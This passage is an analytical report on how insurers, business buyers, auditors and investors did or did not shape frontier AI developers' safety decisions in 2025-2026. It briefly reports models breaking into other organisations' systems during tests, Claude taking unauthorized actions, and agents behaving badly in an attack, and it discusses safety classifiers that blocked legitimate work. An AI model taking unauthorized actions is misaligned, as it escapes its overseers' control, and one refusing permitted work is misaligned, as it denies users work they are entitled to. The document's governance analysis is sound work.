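The insurer could instead set a deductible, the first part of any claim, which the developer pays itself. The filter cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point, so on average it saves the developer 1 percent of the deductible each year. With a fixed premium, the deductible would have to exceed $300 million before the filter saved the developer more than it costs. A deductible that large would leave the developer paying most of a $500 million claim, which defeats much of the purpose of insurance.

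### What insurers have excluded

In 2025 three large American insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, asked state regulators to let them exclude AI risks from companies' policies. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, citing the *Financial Times*, says the insurers feared billions of dollars in claims. They could point to Wolf River Electric, a solar company that sued Google for at least $110 million over false statements in an AI-generated search summary.

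W. R. Berkley proposed the broadest wording, which would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions and wanted the option of using them later, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

Insurers most fear many claims arriving at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could handle a single loss of $400 million, but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error. Insurance normally works because one customer's accident doesn't make another's more likely. But a fault in a model used by thousands of businesses can affect all of them at the same time.

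The exclusions became easier to use in January 2026, when Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced three optional forms for general liability policies. These are the policies businesses buy to cover ordinary claims by other people. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes what each form removes:

| Form | Claims it excludes when they arise from generative AI |
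|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury, which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal or advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the cover for products and completed work |

Before these forms existed, most policies did not mention AI, so they might cover an AI claim because nothing excluded it. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains that insurers call this "silent AI" cover. Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risks are still covered this way, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* article from October 2026.

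By the middle of 2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The number of insurers is much smaller, because one that operates nationally files in many states. Insurers also don't necessarily use the exclusions they file, and the article describes the rollout so far as limited. It advises businesses to worry more about older exclusions, such as those for data breaches, which can also defeat a claim involving AI.

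AIG and Chubb had the option of using Verisk's forms in October 2026. AIG said it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Verisk was considering further exclusions, including one for AI agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if their insurer excluded AI. Marsh is paid to arrange cover, so it has a commercial reason to object, but insurers could lose business if it gave clients that advice.

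These exclusions mainly affect companies that use AI. A shop that loses its cover may stop using a chatbot. The developer would then lose a customer, but the model would be no safer. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) treats slower adoption as the main danger and proposes four policies that would make insurance speed adoption up.

The shop could also ask the developer for an indemnity, which is a promise to pay for any losses the model causes. This would give the developer a direct reason to prevent accidents. Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 prospectus that it has given indemnities with no upper limit, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Their effect on safety depends on what they cover. For example, a promise to pay for customers' copyright disputes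 would not give Anthropic a reason to make Claude harder to misuse.

### How much cover the developers have

The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025. According to Dey's (2025) summary of the report for Reuters, one source put the figure significantly lower, but all the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might need. Even $300 million would cover only a fifth of the $1.5 billion for which Anthropic settled a copyright class action by authors.

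OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, perhaps through a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Anthropic was reportedly using some of its own funds for settlements. Its prospectus has since confirmed part of this account. According to Sellers, insurance did not pay for the whole copyright settlement. EconoFact noted that it was unclear how much of the settlement Anthropic would pay from its own funds. The prospectus also discloses that cover for Anthropic's directors and officers is getting more expensive.

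A captive insurer avoids moral hazard, since the developer still pays for its own accidents. But if OpenAI insures itself this way, the people who inspect its precautions ultimately work for OpenAI, and there is no outside insurer who might insist on a safeguard.

Specialist cover is still small. The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy that pays up to $50 million for errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has reason to emphasise the demand because he would like to sell such cover, but Anthropic, which has no such motive, gave investors a similar warning. It described the market for AI insurance as "nascent and evolving" and said it might be unable to get some cover at a reasonable price or at all, according to National Law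 Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

Low limits also give insurers little reason to care about the worst accidents. Suppose a developer has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, and a safeguard costing $20 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent an average of $25 million of damage a year, which is more than it costs. An insurer whose policy pays no more than $300 million would save only $150,000 a year. Even if the insurer passed on the whole saving as a discount, it would cover less than 1 percent of the safeguard's cost.

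None of the published accounts of OpenAI's or Anthropic's insurance mentions a condition that made the developer add or tighten a safeguard. Insurance contracts are private, so such conditions may exist without being reported. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often run simulations to see how likely an AI system is to make errors before they agree to insure it, which amounts to an informal audit. A developer can then use the policy to reassure regulators and investors, even if it would pay only a small part of a large loss.

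David Sacks, by then a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested another way for insurers to influence developers. Leading developers had signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls in September 2026. Sacks said that if staff reported a safety problem under the agreement, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny cover to the company's directors and officers. Executives who could lose this personal protection would have a strong reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to discourage staff from putting it in writing.

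### Trout's argument for a mutual insurer

Insurers sometimes make their customers safer and sometimes make them less safe. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) tries to explain when each happens. He compares a world with insurance to one where only markets, lawsuits and their own interests influence companies. Insurance has what he calls a "net regulatory effect" if insurers' efforts reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it.

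He asks first whether companies were already taking too little care before they had insurance. If they were, an insurer has something to correct. Trout finds several reasons to think frontier developers are in this position:

- A developer may cause more damage than it could ever pay for, so part of the cost never reaches it. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". In the $50 billion example, a developer with $10 billion to lose would save only about $5 million a year by halving the risk, a quarter of what the safeguard costs.
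- Developers are racing for market share, which draws money away from safety.
- Safety research costs a lot at the start, and rivals can benefit from the results without paying.
- A disaster at one developer would damage the reputation of them all. Trout compares this to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.
- Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

In his view, whether insurers would correct the problem depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and the structure of the insurance market. He concludes that insurers can do the most good with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a company's customers. Customers can punish a company for a faulty product by leaving, but a stranger harmed by an AI-assisted attack on a hospital can't punish it that way.

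Existing policies typically exclude this kind of catastrophe, and Trout doesn't expect the market to start covering it on its own. Exclusions have spread since he wrote, which is consistent with that view. He therefore wants the government to require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, in a way that encourages them to form a single specialised insurer. The requirement would not extend to routine claims, and a developer could not meet it with a captive insurer that covers only that developer. He thinks the requirement would work best if the law made the developer liable whether or not it was at fault, or made it the only party liable.

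Trout would prefer this insurer to be a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers. America's oldest mutual dates from 1752. If five developers shared losses equally and one caused a $5 billion accident, each of the others would pay $1 billion. They would therefore have good reason to ask about one another's safeguards, and they understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer does. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, which Dattani (2026) wrote with Trout and Rune Kvist, proposes that the mutual enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool their safety research.

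A single insurer would also avoid one of the failures that critics of regulation by insurance have documented, in which competing insurers charge too little to win customers. If it covered the whole industry, it could pay for research that no single developer would fund, because the research would lower every member's risk.

All three men work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that could gain from a law requiring developers to buy insurance. Trout discloses his employer and says that it did not fund his 2025 paper.

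### Objections to relying on insurance

Insurers have little experience to base prices on, and EconoFact notes that they lack reliable data on AI incidents. The shortage is worst for catastrophes. If five developers each had a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster every year, an insurer would wait 200 years on average to see one. It could not tell from experience whether a new safeguard had halved the chance, and would have to rely on tests and expert judgement. Trout responds by looking at how insurers priced catastrophes from cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism.

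Supporters often compare AI with cars, where insurance has worked much better. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that nearly every American state requires drivers to have insurance. Car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, and they want accurate ratings because they pay the claims. AI insurers would have the same motive, but car insurers also handle a huge number of small accidents, from which they quickly learn whether a rating was right.

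A second difficulty is that the losses may be too large to insure. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the insurance industry might not have enough money or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident. A mutual with a handful of members would have even less money, and the same flaw might affect several members at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests adding catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if the disaster happens, and government guarantees. A guarantee brings back some of the moral hazard, because a developer that expects a rescue has less reason to be careful.

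This objection shows that insurance could not compensate everyone after the worst accidents, but it is a weaker argument against the idea that insurance could prevent some of them. An insurer that stands to lose $10 billion has a strong reason to inspect a developer closely, even if the accident would cost $100 billion.

Insurers might also do the job badly. Critics have documented insurers that failed to check on their customers, rewarded them for ticking boxes, or encouraged them to hide information that could help someone sue. A mutual is especially vulnerable because the companies it inspects also own it. They might agree on lenient standards, or on expensive ones that keep out new competitors. Trout considers the further objections that insurers would become a political lobby and that insurance would crowd out rules that governments make in advance.

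Trout's case that an ordinary insurance market won't make frontier models safer is stronger than his case that a mutual insurer would. His proposal depends on developers inspecting each other honestly even though they compete fiercely, and on a legislature willing to require these inspections.

### What business customers have a reason to pay for

Insurers make safety profitable by charging more for higher risk. Business customers could also make it profitable by paying more for a safer model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* presents a game in which customer firms bear the cost of accidents and pay the model's provider an access fee. The game predicts how much each side will spend on safety.

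In the model, a firm's cost for each unit it sells, *c*ᵢ, depends on how much safety training the AI has had:

*c*ᵢ = *a* + *b* / (*k*ᵢ + (*n* + 1)^ρ)^β

Here *n* is the number of training examples the provider collects for safety, and *k*ᵢ is the number the firm adds. The cost with perfect training is *a*, *b* sets how expensive accidents are, and β sets how quickly training reduces them. The exponent ρ is included because a firm's own examples are usually more relevant to its business than the provider's.

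Suppose that ρ and β are both 0.5 and *b* is $1. If the provider collects 9,999 examples, they count as 100, and accidents cost each firm 10 cents per unit. A firm that adds 300 examples of its own raises the total to 400 and halves that cost to 5 cents. The provider could halve it for every customer by collecting another 150,000 examples. If all examples cost the same, this is cheaper than having each firm collect its own 300 only when more than 500 firms use the model.

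The provider may still spend too little when its own work would be the better choice. Suppose a safety improvement would cost the provider $6 million and save its customers $10 million. If bargaining gives the provider half of that saving in higher fees, it receives $5 million and loses $1 million. It will not make the improvement, although the provider and its customers together would gain $4 million. The paper's general result is that a provider may under-invest because its fees capture only part of the benefit of its safety work.

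The customer firms, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because they compete with one another. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its competitors, so part of its gain comes at their expense.

Rules that set a minimum level of safety, for either the provider or the firms, increase spending on safety in the model. Very strict rules reduce profits and might slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

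These results depend on several assumptions. The main version of the model has one provider, so no rival can win customers by offering a safer AI. The provider bears no accident costs, although the paper finds that making it liable leads to similar results. In the model, more safety training never makes the AI less useful, whereas Anthropic's stricter classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocked more legitimate work. Most importantly, the model covers small errors, such as bad advice from a travel agent's chatbot, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

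### Whether buyers choose by safety

The insurance startup AIUC publishes a standard, AIUC-1, meant to help businesses recognise safe AI products. It applies to AI agents, which are products that use a model to carry out tasks, and covers security, safety, reliability, data protection, accountability and harm to society. Independent auditing firms such as Schellman check whether companies meet it.

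AIUC-1 therefore applies to products built on a frontier model, not to the developer's decision to release the model. It could still influence a developer indirectly if companies kept failing the audit because of the same fault in the underlying model, since they could then take a specific complaint to their supplier. AIUC's co-founder Kvist previously worked at Anthropic, and the company has backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance market, so it is well placed to link the standard to insurance cover.

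New policies for AI users also mostly concern products. The insurer Cowbell will start selling one to small and medium-sized American businesses in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The policy will cover losses when an AI agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or exposes data. A business that wants this cover may set up its agents more carefully, but it cannot change the model they run on.

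The wording of such policies could lead businesses to make new demands of developers. Bloomberg Law describes some policies that cover only a named model used for its stated purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems whose workings the customer can't explain. A company insured for one named model has a reason to ask the developer not to replace it without warning. The black-box exclusion is harder to avoid because, as Anthropic concedes, developers cannot fully control what their models do.

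Buyers' actual choices are better evidence than their survey answers, because a manager can say that safety matters without acting on it. The best evidence would be a contract that a developer lost because of a poor safety result, or a buyer's scoring sheet that gave safety enough weight to change the winner. The business that Anthropic lost after the Pentagon's designation isn't evidence of this kind, because those customers were reacting to the government rather than to a safety result.

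AI Frontiers argues that customer demand is too weak a signal to produce enough investment in safety. That is probably right for harms to people other than the customer. It is less clear for problems with privacy, reliability and accuracy, which harm the customer directly and which the customer can often see. Customers can also press for looser safeguards, as the Pentagon did with Claude.

### How audits could supply the missing information

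Insurers and buyers have trouble telling a careful developer from one that only claims to be careful. Suppose an insurer covers two developers, one with the filter from the first example and one without it. Based on their risks, the first should pay a premium of $6 million and the second $12 million. If the insurer can't tell which is which, it has to charge them both about $9 million, and the careful developer pays $3 million too much. An audit that proved the filter worked would be worth up to $3 million a year to that developer. Without such an audit, a developer has less reason to buy the filter.

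*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that could provide such proof. Independent experts would get secure access to a developer's confidential information, check its claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with accepted standards. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

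The proposal has four levels of assurance, called AALs, which show how much to trust a result. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them. At AAL-2, auditors get more confidential information and a broader view of the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as the next goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

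An insurer that relies on an AAL-1 audit still depends largely on the developer's own claims. The audit may also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. An insurer could write this into its policy by requiring a new check after each major release, which would give it some influence over when releases happen.

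Under the proposal, the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators would see the full report, while others might get a redacted summary. Anthropic's redactions to METR's work show how much a summary can leave out. An insurer could demand the full report as a condition of cover, but a small business buying access to a model couldn't. The business would have to rely on the auditor's published conclusion and trust that the auditor hadn't softened it to please the developer paying for the audit.

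Brundage and colleagues also want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions, buy only from frontier developers with explicit cover for AI risks, and make audits part of public purchasing. These measures would create demand for audits, which private buyers have not yet done, and make it harder for developers to treat insurance as optional. However, explicit cover with a low limit would satisfy the purchasing rule and change very little. Two of the paper's many contributors, Trout and Dattani, work at AIUC.

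### Case record

- **Decision:** No decision by a frontier developer to train, release, restrict or withdraw a model has a public link to an insurer's demand or to business buyers' preference for safer models.
- **What the actors wanted:** Insurers wanted to avoid large losses that they could not predict, and some wanted to sell new policies. Business buyers wanted useful products that would not expose them to lawsuits or bad publicity.
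- **Lever:** The price, conditions and refusal of insurance for the insurers, and the choice of supplier for the buyers.
- **Direction:** No clear effect on safety so far. Exclusions protect insurers without requiring safeguards, though they leave developers and their customers with more of the cost of accidents.
- **Likely outcome without them:** Frontier developers would probably have released the same models with much the same safeguards against catastrophic harm. Models might have been somewhat less reliable in everyday business use.
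- **Strength of evidence:** Weak for any influence on frontier releases. Insurers have plainly sought to limit their cover, but nothing public connects this to a developer's safeguards, and private contracts could contain conditions that nobody has disclosed.

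## Investors and the slowdowns of 2026

There is little public evidence that investors changed any of the safety delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Both companies held back models while they were raising money and preparing to sell shares to the public, so their investors had plenty of opportunity to object. They may also have had a reason to, since investors, unlike insurers, can lose money when a model comes out late. Investors favoured caution in the product decision with the clearest reported link to them.

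### OpenAI's plan for adult content

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. OpenAI then moved the launch to early 2026 because it wanted to get better at estimating users' ages. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement in January, it was still promising further work on a version of ChatGPT for adults. In March it postponed the launch again, saying that other features mattered to more users. Later that month the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely.

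The newspaper linked the decision to concerns among staff and investors about the effects of sexual AI content on society. Members of OpenAI's advisory council on well-being had reportedly also warned against the plan, fearing that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get access to it.

The investors' concern is plausible on commercial grounds alone. OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over the deaths of ChatGPT users, some of them teenagers, and Grok's sexualised images had just led regulators to act against xAI. An investor hoping for a successful share listing had more to lose from a similar scandal than to gain from erotica. But the reports named no investor and described no threat to withhold money. OpenAI also had an unsolved problem with age checks, and other products were competing for its engineers' time, so it might well have dropped the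 plan even if every investor had favoured it.

### What a delay costs an investor

Postponing a frontier model is a bigger commercial decision than dropping a feature, though a short delay may cost less than it seems. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blogger's close reading of the company's share prospectus. Suppose, purely for illustration, that its next model would add 20 percent to that figure. A quarter has 13 weeks, so launching the model six weeks late would cost:

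0.20 × $16.8 billion × 6/13 ≈ $1.6 billion

That is less than 0.2 percent of the value of a company worth about $1 trillion.

Losing customers to a rival for good would be much worse. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

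A shift in sales from Anthropic to OpenAI matters less to an investor with money in both. If $1 billion of sales moved, the share belonging to someone who owned 1 percent of each company would fall by $10 million at Anthropic and rise by $10 million at OpenAI. Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon have all invested in both developers or planned to. They would still lose if a slowdown reduced total spending on AI, which is one reason for Nvidia's chief executive to oppose a slowdown.

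### The pauses from August to November

Both developers sent mixed signals before the first pause. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, pointed out that within a fortnight in June they called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to list their shares.

Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to a list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The main decisions and statements on pace were:

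- **August:** OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, after finding that its coming model Astra might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Anthropic said that its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).
- **Around 1 September:** Anthropic disclosed that it had in fact paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. Most of the training had resumed by then, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported.
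- **12 September:** Amodei called for developers to slow the improvement of their models, and Altman agreed.
- **By 14 September:** Altman had ruled out listing OpenAI's shares in 2026, calling it "ill-advised", while Anthropic went ahead with its own listing. Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, contrasted the two.
- **28 September:** OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.
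- **19 November:** Anthropic's shares began trading after a record $81 billion offering.
- **30 November:** Anthropic announced that it would start training its next model at least six weeks late. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, which could leave people unable to understand or control the results. The July attack on Hugging Face also worried Amodei, because a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could do catastrophic damage. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers, but that current models show the problems clearly enough to study.

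Amodei's plan began with outside evaluators inside each company, which Anthropic promised to accept even if its rivals did not. Developers in democracies would then agree on limits, and coordination with other governments would follow. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. That should reassure investors, but it applies only if rivals slow down too.

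In November Anthropic, acting alone, postponed the start of training for its next model from that month to January. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reported that the company would wait longer if its safety and security work was unfinished by then. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another during testing. More than 100 employees were moving to safety projects, joining dozens who had already moved.

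Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Staff may still use the model for safety and security work after checking that it is safe to use internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as the voluntary one.

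Amodei said that Anthropic delayed the training because it wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. He did not credit any investor with the idea, and no public evidence suggests that one had demanded it.

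### What Anthropic's prospectus gives shareholders

Anthropic arranged its share listing so that new shareholders would have very little formal power over such decisions. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What the holder can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | General matters, with one vote a share |
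| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | The same matters, with 50.1 percent of all votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Choosing and removing a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust are supposed to have no financial interest in the company and to know about fields such as AI safety and national security. The Trust's T shares carry no right to profits, and neither does the founders' F share. But each founder also owns more than 240 million ordinary shares, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together the founders own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, so outside investors hold less than the 49.9 percent of votes that the A shares carry.

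Anthropic's public shareholders have votes, although the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concluded that they would have "zero voice". They can't win a general vote that the founders oppose, and they can't choose most of the directors. Business partners have even less formal power through their N shares, but a partner such as Amazon could press Anthropic much harder through its cloud contracts.

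An Anthropic shareholder would also struggle to argue in court that a safety delay misused investors' money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly and the interests of people its conduct affects. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this duty.

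These arrangements protect Anthropic's leaders from being outvoted, but they don't guarantee caution. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to overseeing AI safety. The board has a separate safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

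The founders and employees also own many shares, so they lose money when the price falls, even if no shareholder can dismiss them. At OpenAI in November 2023, a pending share sale gave staff a financial reason to want Altman back. Nearly all of Anthropic's 5,300 employees are now millionaires, according to a *New York Times* article summarised in The Week's *Anthropic*.

The prospectus gave investors little warning that Anthropic would delay on its own. Mowshowitz understood it to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators by itself but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. He also found that its business plan depended on using AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic expected to lose to rivals if it failed at this. He thought the company was playing down how much it would sacrifice for safety to look more normal to investors. The delay five weeks later supports his suspicion,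 because Anthropic did not wait for anyone else to slow down.

### How investors, partners and customers responded

Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the call for a slower pace, which shows that a major investor will not necessarily oppose a slowdown. However, Microsoft had less reason than most investors to worry about which developer would gain from one. It also sells both companies' models to business customers, who might blame Microsoft if a model caused an accident.

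Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, objected that a slowdown would benefit incumbents. One reply is that the legislation Amodei proposes would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so it would not burden small startups. Anthropic's delay also gave its rivals at least six weeks to catch up, which suggests the delay was not meant to protect its position.

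Burry's charge is more convincing when applied to a coordinated slowdown. If every leading developer slowed down together, today's leaders could keep their positions while spending less to compete. A newcomer that reached the frontier would then have to pay for audits, evaluators and secure computing before it had much revenue. That would be a reason to design the rules carefully, but it doesn't show that the safety concerns are insincere, because a policy can be good for both public safety and the companies that propose it.

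Customers were uneasy for a different reason, since a startup that has planned its product around next year's model has an interest in that model arriving on time. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, found that the pledges worried some startups that use the two companies' models, and that the effect on the share listings was unclear.

Rivals can also use a developer's caution to win over investors. After Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected partners in April, OpenAI sent investors a memo claiming that its greater computing capacity gave it an advantage. Some observers also doubted whether Anthropic had enough capacity to offer Mythos more widely, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic*. A developer that restricts a model for safety therefore risks investors thinking it can't meet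 demand.

### What SoftBank's fall can measure

The Japanese investment group SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, reportedly lost more than 11 percent of its market value on Monday 14 September. This was the first trading day after Amodei's essay. An event study estimates how much of such a fall came from the news. It compares the actual return with the return that the rest of the market would lead one to expect:

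abnormal return = actual return − expected return

The simplest way to estimate the expected return is to multiply the market index's return by the share's usual sensitivity to the index. A sensitivity of 1.5 means that the share normally falls by 1.5 percent when the index falls by 1 percent. Assuming that figure for SoftBank, and taking its fall as exactly 11 percent, the abnormal return depends on the index as follows:

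| Return on the index | Expected return on SoftBank | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −11.0% |
| −1% | −1.5% | −9.5% |
| −2% | −3.0% | −8.0% |
| −4% | −6.0% | −5.0% |

The index would have had to fall more than 7 percent to account for all of SoftBank's loss, and a national market seldom falls that far in a day. A researcher would also check how much SoftBank's shares usually move independently of the market. If their abnormal return is typically within 3 percentage points of zero, a return of −9.5 percent is very unlikely to be chance.

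The essay may also have moved the index. Tokyo's main indices include SoftBank and makers of chip-production equipment, all of which an AI slowdown could hurt. Subtracting the market's fall would then remove part of the effect that the study is meant to measure. Using an index without technology shares would reduce this problem.

It is harder to tell which news traders were reacting to, because Altman's statement about the listing became public at about the same time as the call for a slowdown. SoftBank had reason to want a listing, which would make its stake in OpenAI easier to sell. The abnormal return combines the effects of both pieces of news, and a single day's price isn't enough to separate them.

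The market reaction to Anthropic's second essay was similarly confusing. Shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell on 30 November, and Mynavi News linked this to a passage about Anthropic replacing outside software with programs it had written with Claude's help. The timing alone might have suggested that the training delay was the cause.

Even a perfect event study would measure only how traders thought the news would affect SoftBank's future profits. It couldn't show that investors had influenced Amodei or Altman, because both had spoken before the shares fell. The fall could have discouraged later delays, since a developer that has seen its backer lose so much in a day may be more careful about what it announces. But it didn't stop OpenAI from halting GPT-6.1 Astra two weeks later, or Anthropic from putting off its next training run in November.

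### Whether investors hurried the developers

The best sign that Anthropic was adjusting its safeguards to please the market is an announcement it made in early September, when it was expected to publish its prospectus within days. Anthropic said its new models would interrupt users' medical and biology questions 85 percent less often, and that some users would see about 60 percent fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI, which was warning users that Astra's safeguards might block legitimate work.

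Customer complaints are a simpler explanation for this change than pressure from investors. Customers had complained about false alarms since the launch of Fable 5 in June, and fixing a common complaint makes sense whether or not a company is about to sell shares. A more accurate filter can also interrupt fewer people without letting more dangerous requests through. The listing may have made the improvement more urgent, but the only evidence for that is the timing.

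Investors may also have influenced when Anthropic announced the November delay. It did so 11 days after its shares began trading, when it already had the investors' money. It may have feared that an earlier announcement would lower the share price. But it hasn't said when it decided on the delay, and regulators limit what a company can say while it is selling shares. Anthropic cited these rules in October when it declined to comment on its prospectus.

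Anthropic could also risk annoying investors, because it had $131 billion on hand before the listing, by Mowshowitz's count, and was bringing in more cash than it spent. Its shares rose despite the delay. They had earlier dropped below the offer price, but in December they were 45 percent above it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* article. Many things affect a new share's price, so the rise doesn't mean that investors liked the delay, but they clearly did not abandon the company over it.

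OpenAI is a better test of investors' influence because it depends more on their money. It loses far more than Anthropic and has promised to spend around $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade. It still halted GPT-6.1 Astra, and according to the published accounts, its researchers raised the concerns. None of the accounts mentions an investor asking OpenAI to stop or go ahead.

The pressure on OpenAI has grown since then. Its annualised revenue at the end of November was $50 billion, nearly 20 percent below its internal forecast, largely because customers were unimpressed by GPT-6.2. It cut the size of its latest funding round and accepted a lower valuation than it had wanted. Investors told the *Journal* they were more worried about its finances. If OpenAI finds another serious fault in a model before its planned listing in 2027, postponing the release will be harder than it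 was in September.

Some commentators expect the stock market to make the developers less cautious over time. Albergotti (2026), in *The real reason not to IPO*, recalled that both companies were once essentially research laboratories with no Wall Street analysts to satisfy. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg, quoted in The Week, compared Anthropic with Facebook, which kept talking about its mission after its 2012 listing while finding harmful new ways to keep people scrolling. Facebook's founder also had voting control, so the comparison is a warning that protection from shareholders doesn't remove the temptation to please them. It can't yet show what Anthropic will do, because the company had been public for less than two weeks when it announced the delay.

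Amodei believes that market-like forces can make developers safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Those companies then take more interest in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, but doesn't mention investors.

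Investors could influence safety decisions directly by making safety a condition of their funding, but nothing published about Nvidia's or Microsoft's deals with the developers shows that either investor has the right to stop an unsafe release.

### Case records

**OpenAI's plan for adult content**

- **Decision:** OpenAI postponed adult content in ChatGPT from December 2025 and reportedly shelved it indefinitely in March 2026.
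- **What the actor wanted:** Some investors were reportedly concerned about the effects on society. They also had a commercial reason to avoid a scandal.
- **Lever:** Probably their access to OpenAI's management and its need for further funding. No threat is publicly known.
- **Direction:** Harm became less likely, especially to children whom the age checks might have mistaken for adults.
- **Likely outcome without it:** OpenAI would probably still have delayed the plan, and might have shelved it because of its staff, its advisers and its other priorities.
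- **Strength of evidence:** Moderate that investors contributed. Weak that their objections were necessary.

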